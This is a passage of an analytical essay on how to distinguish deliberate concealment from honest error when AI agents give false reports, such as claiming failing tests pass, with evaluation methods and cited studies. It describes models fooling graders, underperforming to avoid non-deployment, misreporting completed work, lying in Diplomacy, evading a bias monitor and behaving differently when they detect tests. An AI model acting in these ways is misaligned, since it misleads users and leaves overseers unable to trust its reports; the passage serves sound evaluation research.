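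They expect training to favour honest confessions because honesty is usually easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, training will favour fooling the grader. The model might also fool the confession grader half the time, but if that grader recognises an honest confession more than half the time, confessing is the better policy. A model that can identify how it cheated can easily supply the evidence.

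In one experiment, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences that had a different number of words. During training, the grader got worse at spotting these failures, while the accuracy of the model's confessions rose to nearly 100%, even though the same grader judged the confessions.

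When models failed to confess, they were more often confused about the original task than deliberately misbehaving. So if the coding agent has had this training and its confession also describes the tests as passing, it is more likely to be still unaware of the failures than to be lying. On one test, training appeared to make confessions worse, but most of the apparent failures to confess were borderline. The model had been told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%, and in these cases it admitted giving wrong answers without explicitly admitting that it did so to stay under the limit.

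Confessions are especially prone to the cueing problem, because the model has to go through its answer point by point and may discover the mistake only then. In the letter example, the reasoning the model wrote before the letter is better evidence. The model noted there that its counts might not be exact, then gave exact numbers anyway. That resembles recklessness in the legal sense more than a lie.

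### Removing the motive

Suppose the coding agent's prompt included the sentence "The client will cancel the contract if anything is still broken." The evaluator makes a second version of the prompt that replaces this threat with a neutral sentence of similar length, then runs the agent many times on each version. If false reports are much more common with the threat, the threat caused some of them.

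*DecepEval* separates concealment from failed retrieval by testing nine recent models on 1,532 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts, files and tools, but one adds a threat, a reward, a gap in supervision or a conflicting demand. Averaged over the nine models and three types of task, the deception rate was about 42 percentage points higher in the version with the addition. The labels depend on a language model's judgement, which agreed with the combined verdict of human annotators on 97 of 100 sampled cases.

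Adding a motive also adds text, which could cause false reports by distracting the model. A further experiment in *DecepEval* provides some evidence against this explanation. Claude Opus 5 worked on tool-use tasks that contained a reward, and a threat, a conflicting demand and a gap in supervision were then added one after another. The deception rate fell from 58.7% with one inducement to 19.3% with four, while explicit refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. If the added text had mainly distracted the model, false reports should have become more common. The evidence is limited to one model and one order of additions, and many of the runs that ended in refusal might otherwise have ended in a false report. Testing with a neutral paragraph of the same length as the motive, perhaps about an office move, would be more direct and take less work.

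A motive can also work as an instruction. In one example of a conflicting demand, a department requires the agent to preserve the original conclusion of a claim assessment without reopening the review. An agent that complies produces a misleading document, but it may have understood its task as defending the conclusion rather than reporting the evidence. For a clean comparison, the motive should give the agent a reason to state the falsehood without instructing it to do so.

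Deleting a motive from the prompt does not remove any motive that training may have created. If graders rewarded reports of success, the agent may prefer them in every session. Some false reports in the neutral version may therefore also be concealment, so their rate is an upper limit on innocent error.

### Moving the fact closer

The evaluator can test for a retrieval failure more directly by making retrieval easier. One version of the context repeats the log's summary line just before the request for a report. Another keeps only the instructions, the log and the request. Both versions must preserve any motive for concealment, because removing it would change two things at once.

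Du and colleagues found that length alone can hurt a model's performance, even when the evidence is right next to the question. So if the agent still gives a false report after the evaluator moves the line, the evaluator should try the short version before drawing conclusions.

A false report that persists in the short version is very unlikely to be a retrieval failure. It may still be an override, because a strong expectation can prevail over a result the model has just received. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, reported 491 instead of 492.

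If the false report disappears, a retrieval failure becomes more likely, but the agent could still have been hiding the failures. Repeating the summary line just before the request suggests that somebody cares about it, so an agent that was hiding the failures might now expect the user to notice them. Shortening the context can also remove the agent's earlier prediction that the fix would work, which is one source of an override. To test the effect of length separately from content, the evaluator can keep the prediction and cut only unrelated material.

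### Running the same report again

A single false report may be the result of one unlucky token. The evaluator can check this by rerunning the final call 20 or 50 times with nothing changed. If 1 run in 50 is false, chance selection reasonably explains the original. If 45 are false, something in the context or the model consistently produces the falsehood. A small number of runs leaves the rate uncertain, since even 20 true reports in a row are compatible with a false-report rate of nearly 14%.

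Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times. GPT-4o lied at least once on 63.0% of the examples, compared with 44.5% in a single run. If every prompt had the same 44.5% chance of producing a lie, ten runs would produce at least one lie on 99.7% of the examples. The lies must therefore be concentrated on certain prompts.

Consistent omission across runs rules out pure chance, but it is not evidence of intent. An agent may miss a line every time if it is buried in the same place under the same lookalike logs, and a habit could lead it to omit the line just as regularly. Inconsistent omission doesn't rule out concealment either, because an agent could conceal failures in half its runs.

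Repeated runs are most informative when combined with the control question. Suppose the report is false in 40% of runs. If the answers to the control question are also wrong 40% of the time, there is no difference in error rates to explain. If they are wrong only 1% of the time, the model states the fact far more reliably when answering a question than when writing a report, which suggests cueing, override or concealment.

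### Changing the fact

In this test, the evaluator edits the log to show 41 passes, then reruns the agent from the point where it receives the log. The evaluator has to remove or change every trace of the failures, including the error messages and the exit status, or the log will be inconsistent. The evaluator then compares the two sets of runs.

If an agent writes "all 41 tests pass" whether or not the log shows failures, the report alone can't show whether the agent conceals failures or overlooks them, because both kinds of agent would write that sentence. The evaluator therefore has to look at what else the agent does.

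| What happens when three tests fail | Does the report differ from the clean version? | Does other behaviour differ? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misses the failures | No | No |
| The agent registers them, but habit decides the wording | No | Probably |
| The agent writes the report without regard to its truth | No | Possibly |
| The agent conceals them | No | Probably |

If the agent opens the parser file much more often with the failing log than with the clean one, it must have picked up something about the failures, just as the simulated trader must have picked up the insider tip. Differences in the agent's private reasoning, or in how long it works before reporting, can also show that it picked up the failures. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that it missed them, because the agent may have registered the failures and done nothing about them.

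Some changes also bear on motive. If the agent pastes the log under its report when every test passes but leaves it out when some fail, the failures affect what the user sees. A habit of writing "all tests pass" would not obviously produce that difference.

Researchers have used this method most often with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports results from a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who tried six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, the models used information from their context but left it out of their written reasoning.

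Models sometimes switch answers by chance. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models changed their answers 1% to 5% of the time without a hint, and usually 10% to 30% of the time with one. At those rates, chance could account for anywhere from about 3% to half of the switches made with a hint.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open models and 498 questions, and counted 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. A judge model classified 69.7% of these cases as acknowledging the hint. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure in the earlier study, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The judging method also made a large difference. For hints that cited a professor's opinion, the judge model counted an acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases, while a procedure that began with a keyword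 search counted one in 97.3%. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether mentioning the professor is enough to count as an acknowledgement, or whether the model must admit to following the professor's opinion.

A rougher keyword count found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a model that prints only its choice hasn't hidden anything the user asked for. The gap is therefore poor evidence that the models concealed the hint, though it is good evidence that they took it in.

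The pattern across hints is also evidence against guilt as the main cause. Models acknowledged a hint from "unauthorized access" to the answer key 79.4% of the time, but they acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. If they were hiding improper influences, one would expect the opposite. The models that Hao and colleagues questioned did disclose the worse reason less often, but they were explaining themselves to a user, whereas Young mainly measured what models wrote in their reasoning.

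### A worked example with length and motive

The tests are more informative when combined. Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator runs the coding agent 1,000 times in each of four set-ups, with three of the 41 tests failing every time, and counts how often the agent reports that all 41 pass.

| | No motive | Motive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short context | 1% | 9% | 8 points |
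| Long context | 12% | 21% | 9 points |
| Difference | 11 points | 12 points | |

When the agent has no motive to mislead, lengthening the context raises the rate from 1% to 12%. Nobody has given the agent a new reason to, so the extra 11 percentage points are probably innocent failures to retrieve or use the log. However, a long session may create some pressure of its own, for example if the user has been waiting for hours.

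In the short context, adding the motive raises the rate of false reports from 1% to 9%. The first cell shows that poor retrieval is rare there, so at least 8 of every 9 false reports would not have happened without the motive. This is the best evidence in the table that something other than ordinary retrieval failure contributes to the false reports.

The motive raises the rate by about the same number of points in both contexts. With 1,000 runs in each cell, the one-point difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it could easily be due to chance. In relative terms, the motive multiplies the rate by nine in the short context and by less than two in the long one. Both descriptions are correct, so whether the motive "matters more" in short sessions depends on which one the evaluator uses.

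Context length makes a large difference to how an individual report should be interpreted. Suppose an agent with a motive gives a false report in a long context. If the motive never prevents false reports, about 12 of every 21 such reports would have occurred without it. The report is therefore more likely than not to be an ordinary mistake, even though the motive demonstrably increases false reports.

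*DecepEval* offers a rough parallel with real models, but the comparison is only suggestive because its long tasks differ from its tool-use tasks in more than length.

| Model | Tool use, neutral | Tool use, induced | Long task, neutral | Long task, induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% | 36.8% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% | 36.0% | 58.3% | 83.3% |

With an inducement, the two models perform almost the same on tool use. On the long tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely misreports without an inducement, whereas Claude Opus 5 misreports in more than half of the neutral runs. A motive in the prompt cannot explain misreports in neutral runs, so the tests of retrieval and habit should come before anyone describes them as concealment.

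### Why a motive effect may still come from retrieval

Even the 8-point effect in the short context does not establish concealment, because a motive can change what the model retrieves. Attention depends on the whole context, so if the prompt emphasizes how much the client wants a working product, the model may draw more heavily on "38 passed" and less on "3 failed". It would then misreport because of the motive, but without having retrieved the failures. People do something similar when they skim a medical letter for reassurance and miss the bad news.

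Putting the motive after the log reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. The motive then can't affect how the model processes the log, but it can still affect which parts of the log the model draws on while writing.

Changing the fact is a more informative test. If the agent repairs the parser after a failing log just as often with the motive as without it, the motive has not stopped it from using the information about the failures. The control question also helps, as long as the motive is still in the context when the evaluator asks it.

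Evidence of uptake doesn't rule out override, since talk of a satisfied client could also strengthen the habit of writing "all tests pass". To test whether the agent is trying to conceal the failures, the evaluator can vary what the user will know. One version of the prompt states that the user will receive the agent's report but not the full test log, and another states that the user will receive both. Both versions should mention the log equally, because mentioning it reminds the agent to look at it. An agent that writes "all 41 tests pass" to keep the user from learning about the failures has much less reason to do so in the second version, while a habit should operate in both. A large drop in false reports in the second version would therefore favour concealment.

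## Strict and broad uses of the deception label

Tests like these need saved inputs and dozens of reruns, so most people who call a report deceptive have not done them. Many rely instead on premise 4, which holds that a speaker who knows a fact and reports the contrary is trying to mislead. This rule has too many exceptions when applied to language models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 491 after processing the 492 that its tool returned, and a model playing a secret service agent may register the breach and still be writing fiction.

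Someone who gives up premise 4 can still call the coding agent's report deceptive, but has to say in which sense. Using the strict sense requires separate evidence that the agent aimed to mislead, while the broad sense doesn't imply that aim. Which sense is better to use depends on the purpose of the label.

### The case for a broad label

A user who releases broken code because of a false test report suffers the same damage whether the agent hid the failures or overlooked them. Intent is hard to verify, and few users could test for it. Developers are responsible for both faults, since they train the model and often write the software that passes it the logs. If the label required proof of intent, a developer could dismiss almost any complaint by suggesting that the model made a mistake.

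In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) give a well-known broad definition of deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Under this definition, the system doesn't need to have beliefs or goals. For reducing risk, they think the relevant question is whether it shows patterns of behaviour that people would call deceptive in a human. A 2025 survey with the same main title bases its definition on signalling theory from the study of animals.

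One of Park and colleagues' main examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded it. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out a change of mind, whether or not CICERO had beliefs in any strict sense. Another time, CICERO went offline for ten minutes and told a human player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues call this a bald-faced lie, but they give no evidence that CICERO's input recorded the outage. If it didn't, the excuse was a fabrication like o3's story about the MacBook, and it would not count as deception under the availability criterion.

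Park and colleagues' definition is narrower than the availability criterion in another respect. It excludes accidental falsehoods, and "systematic" describes a pattern, so nobody can apply the definition to a single report. Under this definition, an agent that occasionally overlooks a line in the log, without favouring good or bad news, is unreliable but not deceptive. An agent that reports success regardless of the log, because training rewarded such reports, is deceptive. An agent that copied the habit from human text would probably count too, since Park and colleagues include the imitation of common misconceptions. The availability criterion gives the false reports of all three agents the same label.

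Some critics object that language models only play roles or predict words. Park and colleagues reply that a model can still adopt a deceptive role, and that researchers can observe whether its outputs lead people to false beliefs. Their reply is a good reason to measure this pattern, but not to call it deception. A car maker is responsible for a speedometer that reads low, and can recall the cars without describing the fault as deception.

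The broad sense of deception, which requires no aim, can also lead readers to infer one. If a study finds that a model "deceives" in 5% of sessions in this sense, readers may conclude that the model is trying to mislead them in 5% of sessions. They would then be accepting the conclusion of premise 4 without evidence.

### The case for a strict label

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) finds this kind of exaggeration, among other faults, in research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, which seemed to show that she could combine words to make new meanings, but her trainers had not worked out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace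 later recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in studies of scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes and a lack of control conditions. In their view, an agent deceives only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. Researchers who have not established both should be cautious about using the word, because the model may simply have made a factual error.

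One experiment that Summerfield and colleagues criticise is close to the omission cases. A model acting as an assistant for a fictional maker of electric vehicles was asked to write positive comments about the company's research. It was supposed to report any unethical requests during an audit, but it did not mention this one. The original researchers called this spontaneous deception. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model may not have considered the request unethical. If so, it had the relevant fact but had never made the judgement it was accused of hiding.

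They also discuss the objection that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because it could be catastrophic. They reply that the stakes should not change how anyone assesses the evidence, because exaggerated claims damage the whole field's credibility. That seems right, but people can act on evidence that falls short of proof. An operator who sees a one-in-five chance that an agent is hiding failures has good reason to check its logs, and can do so without claiming that the agent lies. Some newer experiments also answer part of the criticism. *DecepEval*, for example, compares paired tasks with and without an inducement.

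Smith and colleagues favour the strict sense for a more practical reason. Developers can find many misleading habits, such as flattery, with behavioural tests and reduce them with ordinary training. A model that deceived strategically might recognise those tests and work around them, so a detector is more important for strategic deception. But to check that a detector works, researchers need examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them.

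Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from research on animals. A stick insect's camouflage is passive deception, because the insect can't stop doing it. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens the door. They call this conditioned deception. A poker player's bluff is tactical deception, because it depends on what the player thinks the opponent will believe. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that suggests conditioning.

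The same question arises for a model trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have acquired a reflex of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a reflex because the training task was so narrow, but say that finding out would take further investigation.

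The strict sense's main weakness is that it may apply to almost nothing. Smith and colleagues themselves think current models may never deceive strategically in natural settings, and a label that fits no cases can't help a developer compare two models. They accept that lower-level deception causes harm, and suggest that detectors for specific, observable faults may be easier to build. It is therefore better to use "deception" in the strict sense, as long as evaluators also count false reports that don't qualify.

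### How often the criterion would be right

How much the choice matters depends on how many false reports involve concealment. Suppose a coding agent writes 1,000 reports, of which 50 are false. In 10 of these it conceals a fact in its context, and in the other 40 it misses one. The availability criterion flags all 50 false reports and no true ones, but only 20% of the flagged reports involve concealment.

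Now suppose the evaluator asks a control question after each flagged report, and keeps the label only if the model can state the fact. If 95% of the concealing runs and 30% of the others pass, 9.5 concealments and 12 misses remain on average. The share of concealments rises to about 44%, so the label is still wrong more often than right. In general,

share = c·p / (c·p + m·q)

where c is the number of concealments, m the number of other false reports, and p and q are the shares of each that pass. The result is sensitive to all of these assumptions:

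| Concealments | Other false reports | Concealments that pass | Others that pass | Share before the question | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 95% | 30% | 20% | 44% |
| 10 | 40 | 95% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 10 | 40 | 95% | 60% | 20% | 28% |
| 10 | 40 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 29% |
| 1 | 49 | 95% | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| 40 | 10 | 95% | 30% | 80% | 93% |

In the fourth row, the model maintains the falsehood in half of the concealing runs when the evaluator asks. The share rises only slightly, and the evaluator also clears five real concealments.

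Overrides make the control question even less useful, because a model that has taken up the fact can usually state it. If 20 of the 40 innocent reports are overrides and 95% of those pass, concealments make up only about 28% of all the reports that pass. It can help to rerun the remaining cases with a prompt stating that the user will also receive the log. If the false report then disappears in 70% of the concealments and 20% of the misses among the 21.5 cases left in the first row, concealments make up about 73% of the cases where it disappears. But the two tests together exclude a third of the original concealments.

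Nobody knows how often a real agent's flagged reports come from misses, overrides or concealment. Someone who treats every flagged report as a lie implicitly assumes that misses and overrides are rare compared with concealment.

### Measurements in production

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, which comes closest to providing real base rates, defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. This definition is broad because it doesn't mention an aim, but it excludes some cases that the availability criterion includes. For example, if the agent overlooked the failing lines, its reasoning may also say that the tests passed, in which case the report represents that reasoning accurately.

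On a separate labelled set, 81% of the flags from the monitor OpenAI used to read the models' reasoning were correct. That figure may not hold in production, because it depends on how common deception is, and OpenAI does not report what share of the labelled set was deceptive. If half of it was, the monitor wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest conversations. In production it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's responses, so the two samples would have to be very different. For 81% of production flags to be correct, the monitor can wrongly flag only about 0.4% of honest responses. If it wrongly flags 1% of them and still catches 84% of the deceptive ones, only about half of its flags are correct.

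In the 2026 successor, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying information. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last response in each conversation, and could read the reasoning behind it when looking for misalignment. The table shows the rates of several kinds of misreporting in production, per 100,000 responses.

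| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting completion of work | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 34.5 |

Separate categories are more informative than one deception rate. For example, "lying about tools" more than tripled between the two models, while misrepresentation of completed work hardly changed. But the category names may imply more than the labels establish, since "fabricated facts" could include both deliberate invention and honest confusion. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may be imperfect and that identifying strategic behaviour often depends on reasoning that reveals the model's intent. Smith and colleagues see the same limit in any label based on reasoning, because deception that the model never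 writes out is labelled benign.

Williams and colleagues also estimated rates before release by having the new model write the next response in real conversations with an earlier model. For GPT-5.4, this method predicted 198 cases of lying about tools per 100,000 responses, close to the actual rate, and 127 cases of fabricated facts, well under half the actual rate. Real conversations are useful here because models can often recognise a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of sessions from conventional evaluations as evaluations, but only 5.4% of production conversations. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 showed awareness that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation in 14% of samples, and Apollo could not rule out that the model behaves better in tests than elsewhere.

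These production rates aren't enough to settle the question about the coding agent. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments and all API and Codex traffic, where long test logs are most likely to appear. They did simulate about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, but mainly to test whether they could reproduce tool results realistically.

### When the judge misses the fact

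A model that judges a long transcript can miss facts for the same reasons as the model that wrote the report. It can accept a false report because it missed the failing line, or flag a true one because it missed a later run in which every test passed. Even a low rate of wrongly flagged true reports matters, because most reports are true. Suppose the judge catches 90% of the 50 false reports in the invented example and wrongly flags 1% of the 950 true ones. It flags about 55 reports, of which 9, or 17%, involve concealment. If it wrongly flags 5% of the true reports, the share of flagged reports that involve concealment falls below 10%.

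The judge also searches the log for failures because it was instructed to look for contradictions, whereas the user asked the agent only for a summary. The judge's ease in finding the line is therefore poor evidence that the agent noticed it.

Judges can also disagree because they apply different criteria. In one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), a monitor checked the model's reasoning for anything suspicious, while a separate grader checked the answer for a specific fault. The monitor often flagged suspicious-looking behaviour that did not amount to that fault, and in a few cases it made concrete mistakes. When a model attempted misconduct and then admitted it, the grader still counted the attempt, but the monitor might not flag it. OpenAI is dropping this set and another from future system cards until it can fix the grading.

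A simple safeguard is to make the judge quote the line that the report contradicts, then use ordinary software to confirm that the line appears in the agent's input. This catches contradictions the judge has invented. The judge may still overlook a later correction to the quoted line, so a second judge could search only for later evidence that the report was true.

### What a wrong label costs

Suppose researchers use the 50 false reports to evaluate a deception detector. A detector that flags every miss but no concealment would catch 80% of the examples, while a perfect detector of concealment would catch only 20% and appear to fail. Smith and colleagues warn about this problem and advise against mixing reflexive and strategic deception in one evaluation, since the two may have little in common inside the model.

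Wrong labels also lead developers to the wrong remedy. If they reward the agent for admitting failures that it knows about, they may eliminate the 10 concealments, but the other 40 false reports will remain because the agent can't admit failures it has overlooked. The opposite mistake is easier to overlook because the total number of false reports can still fall sharply. If the developers have the software repeat the test summary just before the report, and this cuts the misses from 40 to 4, false reports fall from 50 to 14, but all 10 concealments remain.

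Penalising every false report would address both faults and might teach the agent to reread the log before writing. This works only if the grader checks the log. If the penalty depends on what a monitor finds in the model's reasoning, training may teach the model to obscure that reasoning, a risk Smith and colleagues also mention.

### Graded labels

A labeller doesn't have to choose between "deceptive" and "honest mistake". The label can state how much the evidence has established:

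| Label | Evidence required | What could still explain the report |
|---|---|---|
| False report with the fact available | The model's input contained the fact, and the report contradicts it | A miss, or any of the explanations below |
| Fact retrievable | The model also answers a control question correctly in nearly every fresh copy | A miss while writing the report |
| Uptake shown | The agent's actions or reasoning in that session depended on the fact | Override, indifference to the truth, or role-play |
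| Uptake shown, report sensitive to motive | False reports also become more common when they would bring an advantage | A motive that weakens retrieval or strengthens a habit |
| Concealment shown | Uptake is shown, and either the reasoning states a plan to keep the fact from the reader, or false reports largely disappear when the reader will see the fact anyway | Role-play, if the model treated the reader as fictional |

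A report can receive the last grade without passing through the earlier ones, as when an agent writes in its reasoning "three tests failed, but I'll leave that out so the user approves the work". The absence of such a sentence doesn't prove that the agent missed the information. When evidence supports an innocent explanation, the labeller should add that explanation to the grade, so Claude Opus 4.6's 491 would be "uptake shown, override likely".

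GPT-4's false explanation of its insider trade belongs in the last grade when its private reasoning included the plan to mislead. Smith and colleagues raise a doubt about even this case, because the prompt gave the model an elaborate persona as a trading bot called Alpha. The model may have understood this as an instruction to play a deceptive character. Anyone applying the label should therefore state that the concealment took place in a simulated company.

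Reruns show how a model tends to behave in a situation, but they give only indirect evidence about the original report. Suppose the coding agent reports falsely in 40% of runs when the user won't see the log and in 10% when the user will. If sending the log never causes a false report and doesn't otherwise affect retrieval, about three-quarters of the false reports in the first group depended on the user not seeing the log. The original report was then probably concealment, but there is roughly a one-in-four chance that it wasn't.

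The first grade is enough to correct the report, warn the user and hold the developer responsible, which are most of the reasons for using the broad label. Anyone who chooses examples to validate a detector of strategic deception, or tells the public that a model lied, needs the last grade.
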